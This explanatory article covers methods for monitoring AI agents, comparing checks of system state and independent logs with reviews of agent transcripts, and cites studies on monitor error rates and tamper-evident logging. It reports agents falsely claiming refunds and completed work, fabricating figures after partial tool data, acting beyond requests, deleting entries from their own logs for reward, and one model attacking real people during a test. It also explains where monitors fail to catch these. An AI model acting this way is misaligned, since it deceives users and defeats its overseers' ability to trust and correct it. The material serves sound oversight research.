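# Monitoring AI Agents: Checking Logs and System State versus Reviewing What Agents Write

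## What a monitor can look at

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools and acting on the results. A tool call is one command to outside software, such as a database query, a shell command or a request to a payment service. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, which produces only text, an agent also edits files, changes bookings and spends money. It sometimes works for hours, and an early mistake can affect every later step.

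A monitor is a program, model or person that looks for errors or misbehaviour in an agent's work. In the UK AI Security Institute's (UK AISI's) introductory *Technical primer* (2026), the main targets are mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies. It is now typical to use one frontier agent to monitor another, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes such monitors as reviewing the agent's actions, its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it acts or answers), or both.

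Most of this material reaches the monitor as a transcript, a record of the agent's messages, reasoning, tool calls and tool results in order. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the agent stops. For example, a flight-booking agent may end its transcript by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation.

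### Why people do not read it all

Agents produce too many transcripts for people to read them all. The trade site IT Brief UK reported that OpenAI ran a monitor over its own staff's coding agents for five months and covered tens of millions of transcripts. Even the low end of that range is more than 60,000 a day. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts and went to human reviewers, and many of those came from employees deliberately testing the system.

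An alternative is to ask a person to approve each risky step, but people are bad at catching dangerous ones. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably concern harmless commands, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that users miss dangerous ones. To test this, Anthropic recruited 1,053 paid testers and replaced one prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

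Anthropic was arguing for that classifier when it published the numbers, and the testers worked in a practice environment where nothing of their own was at risk. A developer responsible for a live database might check more carefully. But the decline over a session is to be expected from anyone who has just clicked "approve" fifty times.

### A refund of $40

Suppose a customer of an online shop complains that order 1187 arrived damaged. A customer-service agent looks up the order, calls the shop's refund tool, and tells both the shop and the customer that it refunded $40. To decide whether the refund happened, a monitor could look at any of the following.

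| Evidence | Who produced it | Can the monitor test it? |
|---|---|---|
| The payment provider's record | The provider's software, outside the shop | Yes, by querying the provider directly |
| The row for order 1187 in the shop's database | The shop's software, or the agent if it has write access | Partly: the monitor can read the row and compare it with the provider's record |
| The tool call and its result | The agent wrote the call; the refund tool returned the result | Partly: the monitor can look for the effect the call should have had |
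| The agent's final message | The agent | Only against one of the records above |
| The agent's chain of thought | The agent | Hardly: the monitor can check facts mentioned in it, but has no outside record of the agent's reasons |

An agent writes its own tool calls, but they are more than descriptions because software acts on their exact wording. A call to refund $40 on order 1187 is therefore good evidence that the agent attempted that refund. It is not evidence that the money moved, so the monitor also needs the result, which might be an error message or a "pending" status that the agent mistook for success.

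The database row needs care as well. It looks like a hard fact, but its worth depends on what wrote it. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, gives a clear case from AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks such as shopping and payments. Agents there finish by writing "success" or "fail" into a status field in a database. Advani took 1,879 runs in which the agent had failed the task and had filled in that field, using only agent designs that sometimes admit failure. In 75.8% of them the field contained "success". A monitor could read the field directly, without going through the agent's prose at all, and would still be reading the agent's own claim. (The models were old ones, of the GPT-4 generation.)

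In one customer-service run that Advani studied, an airline agent announced a refund of $686 to the customer's card when the database had no record of one. Advani calls this false success and searched for it in 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated service conversations, with agents from eight model families. False success made up 45% of the failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail, but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer can also inspect the state of the system. The customer's access may explain the lower share, but Advani cautions that one such setting is not enough to establish the cause.

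### State checks and text reviews

A state check compares an agent's work with system state, tool outputs or independent logs. For order 1187, it could be a short script that retrieves all refunds on the order from the payment provider and passes only if there is exactly one, for $40. In a text review, a model or person makes a judgment based on what another agent wrote. For the same order, a model might read the conversation and decide whether the agent had resolved the complaint.

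Checking system state and reviewing what an agent writes can't simply replace each other. Anthropic's guide contains a sample test for a refund task very like this one. A state check requires the ticket's status to be "resolved" and the refund's to be "processed". A language model also applies a written rubric that covers whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly, and based its answer on the policy it had looked up. Both are needed because the database doesn't record empathy, and an agent can write a sympathetic reply without refunding the $40.

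Most real monitors fall somewhere between these two, because a transcript contains both what the agent wrote and output from the software it called. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) used this difference in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They asked agents to review sets of files, then used a program to search the tool results. The program counted a file as touched if at least one line unique to that file appeared in those results. This is a state check, even though it uses only the transcript. A language model then received the agent's final report and a list of touched and untouched files, and judged whether the report was candid about any gap. This second step is a text review with access to the ground truth, which is the fact a claim is checked against, obtained without relying on the agent that made the claim.

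Agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of 1,140 runs, even though reading a single line was enough for a file to count as touched. In 80.4% of those runs, the report either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. A monitor with only the final reports would have had little evidence that files had been skipped.

A monitor can also review only part of the transcript. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier guarding Claude Code receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The engineers removed the agent's prose so that the agent could not talk the classifier into a bad decision, and removed the tool results because an attacker can plant instructions in them. Without those results, if the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent found the ID in a query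 or made it up. In the shop example, this monitor would see a complaint about order 1187 and a call to refund $40. It could judge whether the call was appropriate, but could not tell whether the provider had accepted it.

The source of a piece of evidence and whether the monitor can check it independently matter much more than its format. An agent can write an unsupported claim of success in a structured field, and a chat transcript can include an accurate copy of a bank's reply.

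### The same problem in auditing

Financial auditors have worked with this distinction for a long time. A company's managers assert that certain sales took place and certain assets exist, and the auditor has to decide how far to believe them. The PCAOB, the board that oversees audits of US public companies, sets its standard for evidence in *AS 1105*. Under that standard, evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company is generally more reliable than evidence from internal sources alone, and evidence the auditor obtains directly ranks above evidence obtained indirectly. Auditors may question the company's staff, but the answers alone are not enough evidence to support a conclusion. An older PCAOB text treats management's written representations as part of the evidence but "not a substitute" for audit procedures.

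British auditors work from similar principles. Under the UK Financial Reporting Council's *ISA (UK) 500* (2020), information from an independent source may increase the assurance that an auditor draws from internal evidence, including management's own statements. The IAASB's *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), open for comment until December 15, 2026, would strengthen the international standard's requirements for evaluating whether information is relevant and reliable.

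Most of this also applies to monitoring an agent, with the agent in management's place. The provider's record corresponds to the independent source, and the agent's final message corresponds to management's statement. The PCAOB also has a rule for electronic information that a company receives from someone else and then gives to the auditor. The auditor must understand where the information came from, and must test either whether the company modified it or whether the company's controls over it work. A payment confirmation that the agent pastes into its own message is similar, because it may have come from the provider but it reached the monitor through the agent.

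Under the standard, more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality, so making an agent's explanation longer does not make it better evidence. The standard also treats reliability and relevance separately. For example, the provider's record is excellent evidence that $40 moved, but it does not show whether the customer was entitled to the money.

### How often a monitor is wrong

A monitor's miss rate, also called the false-negative rate, is the share of bad cases it lets through, and its false-positive rate is the share of good cases it flags. The catch rate is one minus the miss rate.

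None of these is quite what the person receiving the alerts wants to know, which is how many of the flagged cases are really bad. That share is the monitor's precision, and it depends on the base rate, the share of all cases that are bad to begin with:

precision = (catch rate × base rate) / (catch rate × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The top of the fraction is the share of all cases that are bad and flagged. The bottom is that share plus the share of all cases that are good but flagged.

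When dangerous actions are rare, even a monitor with a low false-positive rate can produce mostly false alerts, and the number of false alerts grows with the number of transcripts. Anthropic found that its Claude Code classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted, and wrongly flagged 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, a monitor with these error rates would catch 83 of the 100 dangerous actions in every 100,000, but would also flag about 400 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Its precision would be 83 / (83 + 400), or roughly 17%, so about five alerts in six would be false. If one action in 100 were dangerous, precision would be about 68%.

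The miss rate is usually the less reliable of the two measurements, because it requires known bad cases, which are hard to find. A miss rate of 17%, or nine out of 52, would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 10% to 30%. UK AISI had the same difficulty with a monitor that searched for cheating in its tests of AI models. Its researchers estimated the miss rate against examples they had identified by hand, and they treat the monitor's counts as lower bounds.

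State checks have error rates too. A script that asks only whether a refund exists for order 1187 will pass a refund of $400.

### Error, overreach and deceit

What a monitor should look at also depends on the kind of failure it is meant to detect. Three kinds matter here, and the refund can go wrong in each way.

In an honest error, the agent gets a fact wrong. Perhaps the refund call timed out and the agent assumed it had succeeded, or the agent refunded the wrong order, 1178. The agent's reasoning then matches its final message, but the message doesn't match the records. A check of the system state would show that the $40 refund is missing, but someone reviewing only the text could miss this.

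Overeager action leaves almost the opposite trace. Suppose the customer asked only where the parcel was, and the agent refunded $40 to be helpful. The provider's record, the database row and the final message all match, and the agent's report is true, but nobody authorised the refund. To notice this, a monitor has to compare the action with the customer's request and the shop's policy, which takes some interpretation. Anthropic found this hard even for a capable model. In most of the misses its engineers examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. In one case, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR", a set of proposed code changes, and the classifier accepted this as consent to overwrite the project's history.

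Deliberate misbehaviour can look just like honest error. Suppose a refund fails, and the agent notes the failure in its reasoning but tells the customer that the money is on its way. The provider's record and the final message are the same as if the agent had been confused. Only the chain of thought differs, and only if the agent wrote its reasons down. An agent with enough access might also alter the record to fit its story. Smyth and colleagues avoid having to infer intent by defining overclaiming as a mismatch between report and record. That is a sensible way to count cases, but it is less help to the shop, which would fix a flaky refund tool if the agent was confused and withdraw the agent if it was deliberately misleading customers.

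Anthropic's engineers list one more cause, prompt injection, in which someone redirects the agent by planting instructions in a web page or file. The sign of this is the planted text in a tool result, which is part of the transcript even though the agent did not write it.

Different kinds of failure can be hard to tell apart even when a monitor can read the agent's reasoning. During a cybersecurity test at UK AISI in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, attempted an attack on real people outside the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, which looks like an honest error. But its justifications were invalid, and it frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that doing so would harm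 real people. The record of its actions was enough to establish the attempt, but to judge what kind of failure it was, the investigators had to question the model, rerun the scenario, and explain the model's written reasons as well as its actions.

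## Checking results against system state and tool outputs

A state check has four parts: a condition that must hold, a query to the system, a comparison, and a verdict of pass, fail or cannot tell. In the refund script for order 1187, the condition is that the payment provider's records show exactly one refund, for $40. The script needs no language model and does not use the agent's final message.

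Querying the system state is worthwhile because models that only read the transcript are poor at spotting false success. Advani gave five models conversations from tau2-bench and asked whether the agent had completed the task. They were scored by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing scores 0.5. No model scored above 0.65 with any prompt, even when the prompt included the full task specification. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may do better, but they would still have to infer a result that a query can check directly.

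### Pass, fail or cannot tell

A state check tests only what someone wrote into its condition. In the refund script, "exactly one" catches a double refund, but the condition also needs the word "completed" to exclude a refund that is still pending.

The query also has to find the right record, which is harder when identifiers repeat. *When Does a Cross-Device Run Justify PASS?* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at the payments company Ant Group in which a phone touches a payment terminal and should then open a certain page. The checking software passed the phone based on a genuine screenshot, but the screenshot showed the terminal instead of the phone.

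They then built a controlled study in which several transactions shared the same identifiers. A baseline checker received every record and the full rules, and passed 160 of the 1,532 claims that should not have passed. When it also received a list of which records belonged together, it passed five of them. A program that linked records by a fixed rule passed none, but the researchers had chosen that rule when they built the study, and a real payment system doesn't come with such a rule.

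The "cannot tell" verdict is easy to leave out. In one round of tests at Ant Group, four payment calls all returned success, but buyers had paid for only two of the orders, and the other two were still awaiting payment. Liu and colleagues point out that nobody could call those two orders failures without a deadline and a later check. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), which proposes written contracts for business agents, distinguishes four results of a lookup: it found a value, it worked and found nothing, it failed, or it returned something out of date. A failed lookup must never be recorded as zero or "false". Whether an empty result shows that the value doesn't exist depends on how complete the source is.

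For order 1187, that gives the following verdicts.

| Reply from the payment provider | Verdict |
|---|---|
| One completed refund of $40 | Pass |
| One completed refund of $400 | Fail |
| Two completed refunds of $40 | Fail |
| One refund of $40, still pending | Cannot tell yet; query again before a deadline |
| No refund on the order | Fail if the provider's records are complete and current, otherwise cannot tell |
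| Timeout or error | Cannot tell |

Checks can return "cannot tell" for a large share of cases. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested whether the simulated tools in agent benchmarks behave as documented. It split each documented behavior into clauses that a program could check. On tau2-bench, 96 of 180 clauses were untestable because no test call had reached the state in question. If the only possible verdicts had been pass and fail, all 96 would have been marked as one or the other.

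### The database comparison in tau-bench

The simplest full example of a state check is tau-bench, which the company Sierra launched in June 2024. It is a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop. An agent talks to a simulated customer, follows a written policy, and calls tools that read and change a database. When the conversation ends, the grader compares the final database with the one a correct agent would have left. For some tasks, it also checks the agent's replies for required text.

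Comparing the whole database is stricter than checking a single refund. An agent that issues the right refund but also cancels someone else's flight fails. The airline tasks in tau2-bench, the successor, make this comparison with a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any record changes.

Comparing database states doesn't distinguish a correct refusal from doing nothing. If a customer wants a refund on a non-refundable ticket, a correct agent looks up the booking and says no, which leaves the database unchanged. An agent that does nothing also leaves it unchanged. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that a do-nothing agent scores 38% on tau-bench's airline tasks and 6% on its retail tasks.

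Answer keys can be wrong too. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the original airline tasks lists known problems in 24 of the 50, including incorrect answer keys and contradictions in the policy. A correct agent could fail such a task. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, the current version, includes corrections from outside audits, including one by Amazon. Sierra still grades its newer banking tasks by whether the right updates reached the database.

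An exact comparison works for amounts, dates and seat numbers. It works less well for an email, which an agent could word correctly in many ways. *MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark with 35 simulated services, therefore combines several checks. Code tests exact properties of the final state, such as whether the agent sent exactly one reply in a given email thread. A language model compares the agent's database changes with those of a reference solution and accepts other valid wordings. Separate model judges review the final message and whether the agent followed instructions. An attempt must pass every check that applies to it.

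Some of their tasks include instructions on how to do the work, such as checking a prerequisite before acting. In those tasks, 30.6% of failed attempts reached the required outcome but broke an instruction. A check of the outcome alone would have passed these attempts. Some of the instructions concern the order of the agent's steps, which the final database may not record.

### The tool's reply is not the record

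A tool's success message does not prove that the system changed, so confirming the change takes a separate query. Bellibatlu and colleagues found an example in MedAgentBench, a benchmark in which agents work with simulated patient records. When an agent tries to write to a record, the software replies that the request was "accepted and executed successfully", but no record changes. The benchmark's designers described this simplification in their paper, but the agent never sees that description. The grader treats the success message as evidence of the write. None of the 150 tasks that require a write has a grader that reads the record back. The published scores on these tasks therefore show how often agents sent a correctly formed request.

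AgentDojo, a benchmark for testing agents' security, has smaller mismatches between what its tools report and what they store. The tool that reserves a rental car drops the end time from the stored booking but still prints it in the confirmation, so someone reading the confirmation would have no reason to doubt it. Of the 25 AgentDojo tools that change something, at least five differed from their documentation as the researchers interpreted it. These are simulated tools, which developers tend to build quickly, so the proportion may not hold for a bank's software.

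Even the full database comparison can miss a broken tool. When an agent cancels a flight in tau2-bench, the tool doesn't release the seats as it should, because the developers never wrote that part. The expected database comes from running the correct actions through the same tool, so the seats are unreleased in both databases and the two match.

A monitor should read the record again after the action, preferably without relying on the tool that performed it. To check a refund, for example, it should query the payment provider directly. The provider's record will show whether the refund was issued, as long as nobody has altered it.

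### Four stages for checking an answer

Unlike benchmarks, real work rarely comes with an answer key, but a monitor does have the outputs of the agent's tools. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested how much a monitor can achieve by checking an agent's final answer against those outputs.

They built a sandbox with a real file system, real databases, a local web server and a restricted command line, and wrote 30 multi-step tasks with known answers. During a task they could break one tool in one of nine ways. Some faults were obvious, such as a timeout, a missing file or a denied permission. Others returned damaged data. In one of these, which they call partial success, the tool returns a plausible result with part of it missing. Every task had another route to the answer. Four agents (Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5) attempted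 each task three times under each fault that could apply to it, for a total of 2,100 faulted runs.

A separate model compared each final answer with the known one and put it in one of three groups. An answer was correct if the agent gave the right result by any method, fabricated if the agent asserted wrong or unsupported values, and an honest failure if the agent reported that the data was unavailable or gave no result. Two other models applied the same scheme to a sample and agreed with each other on 94% of runs, so the grading appears reliable.

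Without a monitor, the agents were correct in 45.6% of runs and fabricated in 17.3%. The fabrication rate depended heavily on the kind of fault. When the system denied permission, 15.3% of runs ended in fabrication and 78.1% in honest failure. With partial data, 38.3% ended in fabrication. To confirm that the returned content caused this difference, the researchers broke the same tools at the same points and varied only what the tools returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs after partial data and in 16.0% after a plain refusal.

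The monitor had two components. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviewed the agent's work after every step once an error had appeared, and could send up to five corrections per run. The second checked each submitted answer in up to four stages. Suppose the shop wants its total refunds for July, and a database query returns three rows of $40, $25 and $60.

- **Grounding.** Code extracts the main values from the answer and looks for them in the tool outputs. If the agent reports $310 and no tool ever returned that number, the answer is unsupported.
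- **Restating.** If the answer contains nothing checkable, such as "I have finished the refund report", the monitor asks the agent to state its result and checks again.
- **Recomputing.** For sums, averages and counts, code repeats the calculation from the rows the agent retrieved. The rows add up to $125, so a reported total of $135 fails. This happens before any veto for grounding, because a correct total may never have appeared in a tool output and would otherwise look invented.
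- **Drift.** A language model judges whether the agent answered a different question. Perhaps it couldn't open the July file and reported June's total instead.

After a veto, the agent gets its answer back with an explanation and may revise it once. A mistaken veto therefore does less harm, because an agent that was right can submit the same answer again.

The grounding stage vetoes an answer only if none of its main values appears in any tool output, so an answer with one genuine figure can pass even if another is invented. Recomputing covers only simple totals, averages and counts. In the reported runs, it vetoed some correct answers when the task required a further step, such as converting a total into another currency.

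The researchers had first tried the simpler approach of asking a language model whether the answer was fabricated. That version issued 118 vetoes, of which 46 rejected wrong answers, 39 rejected correct ones, and the other 33 presumably rejected reports that the data was unavailable. The model had no way to verify the answers, so it rejected correct ones almost as often as wrong ones.

The table shows results for the final design and for a version that left out the drift stage and so used only code to check the final answer. It also shows results for a measure that needs far fewer resources, a short instruction telling the agent to report missing data and never invent a value.

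| | Correct, all faults | Fabricated, all faults | Fabricated, partial data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 45.6% | 17.3% | 38.3% |
| Honesty instruction | 44.9% | 13.7% | 40% |
| Monitor, code-only | 54.7% | 13.4% | 40.7% |
| Monitor, all four stages | 56.3% | 10.8% | 32.1% |

Over 2,100 runs, the full monitor increased correct answers by about 225 and reduced fabrications by about 135. The code-only version achieved most of the increase in correct answers and slightly more than half of the reduction in fabrications.

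Checking answers can't be credited with all of this. The step-by-step supervisor was a stronger model than any of the agents, and it advised them on how to recover. The supervisor appears to have stayed on in the code-only version, so the experiment doesn't separate the value of the checks from that of the advice. The honesty instruction reduced fabrication almost as much as the code-only monitor did, at almost no cost, but it didn't increase the share of correct answers.

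The benefit also varied by agent. Correct answers rose from 19% to 39% for the smaller Llama model. For Claude Haiku 4.5, correct answers fell by 5.7 percentage points and fabrication fell by 6.9. A shop might well accept that trade, since an agent that admits it doesn't know is easier to deal with than one that makes up a number.

### When the tool returns half the data

The last column of the table is the worrying one. On partial data, the code-only monitor did not reduce fabrication at all.

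In one case that Kaynar and colleagues describe, a task asks for total revenue. The true figure is $48,750, but the tool returns only half the rows, with no error message. The agent adds them up and reports $32,000, which is $16,750 too low. This answer still passes all four stages. It states a value, so there is nothing to restate. Recomputing the total from the rows the agent received also gives $32,000. The figure is grounded because it follows from real tool output, and it answers the question the agent was asked.

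The trouble is easier to see in symbols. Let D be the full data, D′ the part that the tool returned, f the calculation, and a the agent's answer. The monitor tests whether

a = f(D′)

when what the shop cares about is whether

a = f(D).

The agent did its arithmetic correctly, but its data had missing rows. The monitor repeated the arithmetic on the same data, so both results are wrong unless the missing rows make no difference.

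The full monitor did a little better, with fabrication falling from 38.3% to 32.1%. Each version had 324 runs, so this is a drop of 20 runs, which suggests an effect but doesn't establish one. The code-only monitor's rise from 38.3% to 40.7% is eight runs and could easily be chance. The full monitor's supervisor starts only after an error appears, and a shortened result looks like success, so the monitor never acted in 224 of the 324 runs with this fault. The honesty instruction didn't help because the agent had no sign that anything was missing.

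The agents rarely checked results themselves. In 91% of the runs with either of the two faults that return damaged data, they repeated the affected call at most once. When the researchers stopped the agents from writing a chain of thought, fabrication on partial data rose from 38% to 52%, perhaps because the agents had less chance to notice that a result looked short.

A second piece of evidence that didn't come through the broken call would catch the $32,000. The monitor could query the database for the table's row count and compare it with the number of rows the agent received. It could also run the sum itself over its own connection. Both are ordinary state checks. The monitor in this experiment read tool outputs from the agent's transcript, which is better than reading the agent's prose, but it never checked the database itself.

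Going back to the source isn't always enough, though. *StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026), a Salesforce system for agents that operate desktop software, adds a final check that queries the machine directly. A fresh model instance receives the task's instructions and access to the files and application data, but sees nothing the agent wrote about its work. In one task, the agent had to import 14 events into a calendar. The downloads folder held a complete file, but the check found only eight events in the calendar's own storage and sent the agent back.

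The check was good at catching this sort of fault but poor at catching almost any other. It passed 68 of the 76 imperfect results that reached it. Only 14 of those had a fault in where or how the agent saved its work, such as a file in the wrong place. Most of the rest contained wrong values or reflected a mistake in reasoning. The check could read the saved value but had no independent figure to compare it with, and when it worked the value out again from the same documents, it tended to reach the same wrong answer.

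The check was still useful. It wrongly rejected only one of the 29 perfect results, and the agent fully completed 26.9% of the 108 tasks with it and 23.1% without it, a difference of four tasks. In general, reading the true system state is a very good way to check whether an agent saved something, but checking whether a saved number is right also requires knowing what the number should be.

### Badly written checks

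People can write these conditions by hand for a benchmark of a few hundred tasks, but a company whose agents do thousands of different jobs a day will want a model to write them. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen et al., 2026) measures how well models do this. Each of 19 models received the instructions and environment for 222 tasks and, for each task, wrote a program that returns pass or fail for any attempted solution. The researchers then ran each program on hidden examples, 4,993 in total, which included correct solutions, correct solutions reached in a different way, ordinary mistakes, and deliberate attempts to fool the check.

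The generated checks were much better at rejecting bad work than at accepting good work. Depending on the model, they rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of bad solutions but accepted only 21.1% to 70.2% of valid ones. The benchmark's score is the sum of the two percentages minus 100, so a check that always gives the same verdict scores zero. GPT-6 Astra scored highest of the 19 models, with 62.1.

If GPT-6 Astra were used as a monitor, it would miss about 5% of bad work and wrongly flag about 33% of good work. If one piece of work in ten were bad, about three in four of its alerts would be false.

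In the records that the researchers analysed, at least 88% of each model's wrongful rejections came from checks that rejected every solution to their task, good or bad. In a separate set of runs with GPT-6 Astra, about a third of its checks rejected every solution. A check that does this gets a perfect score for rejecting bad work, so the high rejection rates for bad work are less impressive than they look.

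In one bank task, for example, the agent has to submit a card application and record why the customer wanted to close an account. The generated check included a list of permitted tools, meant to catch unrelated changes, but the list omitted a harmless query for the customer's past disputes. All nine valid solutions used that query, so the check rejected them all. In a retail task, the check identified office items using a list of keywords that did not include headphones. It therefore counted two items instead of three and rejected every correct solution.

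GPT-6 Astra wrote both of these checks and tried to test them before submitting them. But a model that leaves a permitted tool out of the check will also leave it out of the test, and in some cases the model used up its testing allowance before any correct solution had passed. Yin and colleagues recommend that whoever writes a check should confirm that it accepts a correct solution, then try other solutions that the task allows. They haven't measured how much this helps, but the first step takes little effort and would expose any check that rejects everything.

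The breakdown by type of task is discouraging for checks on system state. Checks on the wording of tool calls accepted 79.2% of valid solutions on average, while checks on the agent's interactions and the resulting state of the environment accepted 27.7%. An agent can reach a good final state in many valid ways, and the models tended to write checks that allowed only one of them.

People make such mistakes too. Before testing any model, the researchers had to discard 45 of their 267 candidate tasks because the original checks were faulty. In 35 of these, the software that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes, confusing "cannot tell" with "pass". This kind of error is dangerous because a check that passes unfinished work could run for months before anyone notices, whereas a shop would soon notice one that rejects every refund.

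### Ten fixes, checked again

Most of this evidence comes from benchmarks, but Lei and Lei (2026), in *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, describe a small case from an online platform they operate, where 19 AI agents work. One agent coordinates the others and announces when it has fixed a fault in the platform's software. Lei and Lei reviewed 179 of its announcements and found ten claims that a specific change had been made to a specific file. They wrote simple rules to check these claims against the code. Each rule took the condition it checked for from the agent's own claim, as some automated verifiers also do.

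The researchers found the expected code for six of the ten claims in the file the agent had named, and for two more elsewhere in the code they searched. They conclude that nobody should accept such claims without an independent check.

The advice is sensible, but ten cases are too few to show how often agents make false claims. The 95% confidence interval for six out of ten is 26% to 88%, so the agent could be usually wrong about its fixes or usually right. All ten claims came from one agent on one platform, and the people who ran the platform checked them.

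The four failures are also weaker evidence than they first appear, because by Lei and Lei's own account the expected code existed somewhere in all ten cases. In two of the failures, the code was in a different file, and the agent may have written the wrong file name. In the third, it was in a file with the right name, but in a folder that the search didn't cover. Lei and Lei call the fourth "not reproducible" because the code is present and they can't reconstruct why their check failed it. At least two of the four failures may therefore be faults in the check.

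Their test of file dates has a similar problem. A claim passes only if someone modified the file at or after the time of the announcement. If an agent fixes a file, confirms the fix and then announces it, the claim would fail, but any unrelated edit the following week would turn the failure into a pass. Three of the ten claims failed this test, and those failures are hard to interpret.

Finding the expected code also doesn't show that a fix works. Lei and Lei looked only at the text of the files. To find out whether the faults were gone, someone would have to run the software and try to trigger them.

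## Whether the log itself can be trusted

A state check can't be more reliable than the record it uses. For order 1187 this is a small worry, because the payment provider keeps the record. Many of an agent's other actions involve no outside party. If the agent changes a customer's address or deletes a file, the only record may be the shop's own log, possibly kept on the machine where the agent works.

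A monitor can treat a log as ground truth only if the log has three properties. Something other than the agent must write it, in a place the agent can't access. Any later change to an entry must be detectable. The log must also be complete, so that if an action has no entry, it did not happen.

The first property matters because agents do interfere with logs they can reach. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) cites experiments by Qin and colleagues in which agents deleted entries from their own traces when asked to, and also unprompted when doing so raised their reward. Cryptography deals well with the second property. Completeness is the hardest to establish, and a log can lose entries without any bad intent, for example when the program that forwards them crashes.

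### Chaining the entries

Append-only storage allows new entries but prevents old ones from being changed or deleted. This protects the log from an agent without administrator rights, but less well from whoever runs the storage. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that if an organisation operates such a log for itself, anyone relying on the log still has to trust the organisation.

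A hash chain doesn't prevent changes, but it makes them detectable. Alongside each entry, the logging software stores a hash computed from that entry and the previous hash:

h_n = H(h_(n−1), entry_n)

Here entry_n is the nth entry, h_n is the hash stored with it, and H is a hash function such as SHA-256, designed so that finding two inputs with the same output is impractical. Each hash depends on the previous hash, and therefore on every earlier entry.

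Suppose the shop's log has three entries for order 1187: the agent calls the refund tool for $40, the tool returns success, and the agent closes the complaint. If someone later changes $40 to $400 in the first entry, h_1 no longer matches it. Correcting h_1 makes h_2 wrong, and correcting h_2 makes h_3 wrong. Removing the second entry breaks the chain too. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, also numbers the entries. Its verification program recomputes the chain from the start and reports where it first breaks and whether an entry is missing or altered.

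But anyone can compute these hashes, so someone with full access to the log can change the first entry, recompute everything after it, and produce a valid chain. Deleting entries from the end is even easier. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) notes that the shortened chain still verifies because all the remaining links are intact.

The remedy in both cases is to give a copy of the newest hash, called the head, to someone who doesn't control the log. If the shop's accountant has last night's head, h_3, a rewritten or shortened log won't reproduce it. Entries added since then aren't protected this way, so a busy system should send out the latest head often.

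### What a valid chain leaves open

With a trusted copy of the head, a valid chain proves that the log contains the same entries, in the same order, as when the copy was made, but not that any of them is true. If an agent writes "refunded $40" when there was no refund, the chain will still verify. The same would have happened if the AppWorld agents that wrote "success" after failing had been writing to a hash-chained log.

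A valid hash chain doesn't prove that the log is complete. An action that nobody logged has no hash, so its absence leaves no gap in the chain. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports a test in which Dai and colleagues injected 28 omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over the log that the agent's harness, the software that runs the agent, kept about itself flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28. The test shows that chaining doesn't protect against such faults, but it can't show how common they are, because the researchers chose which faults to inject.

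Zhao also gives a short proof that more cryptography can't fix this. Suppose the shop claims that a manager approved every refund. In one history, the agent issued two approved refunds and logged both. In another, it also issued a third refund without approval and left it out of the log. The agent's log, its hashes and the accountant's copy of the head are identical in both histories, but the claim is true only in the first, so a monitor that reads only this log can never confirm it. Refuting the claim is much easier, because one unapproved refund in the provider's record is enough, as long as the record of approvals is complete.

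The proof assumes that the agent never logs an action it did not take. False success shows that this assumption does not always hold, but dropping it only makes the agent's log weaker evidence.

A log is more trustworthy when every action has to pass through the component that writes it. If an agent keeps its own log, a bug could let it act without logging the action, according to *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026). *Verifiability-First Agents* (Gupta, 2025) places a separate component between the agent and its tools. For each call, this component signs a receipt containing the time and hashes of the arguments and the result. The receipts cover only the routes the designer thought of, so an agent that finds another way to reach a payment provider leaves no receipt.

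*Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that the service receiving an agent's request sign a receipt for it. For a refund, the payment provider would sign, since it handles the request however the agent sends it. But whoever stores the receipts could hand over only ten of twenty, and those ten would still pass every cryptographic check. To guard against this, the shop can search the whole log itself or have each receipt copied to several independent logs. With several logs, a receipt would stay hidden only if every operator withheld it.

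### The Hugging Face incident

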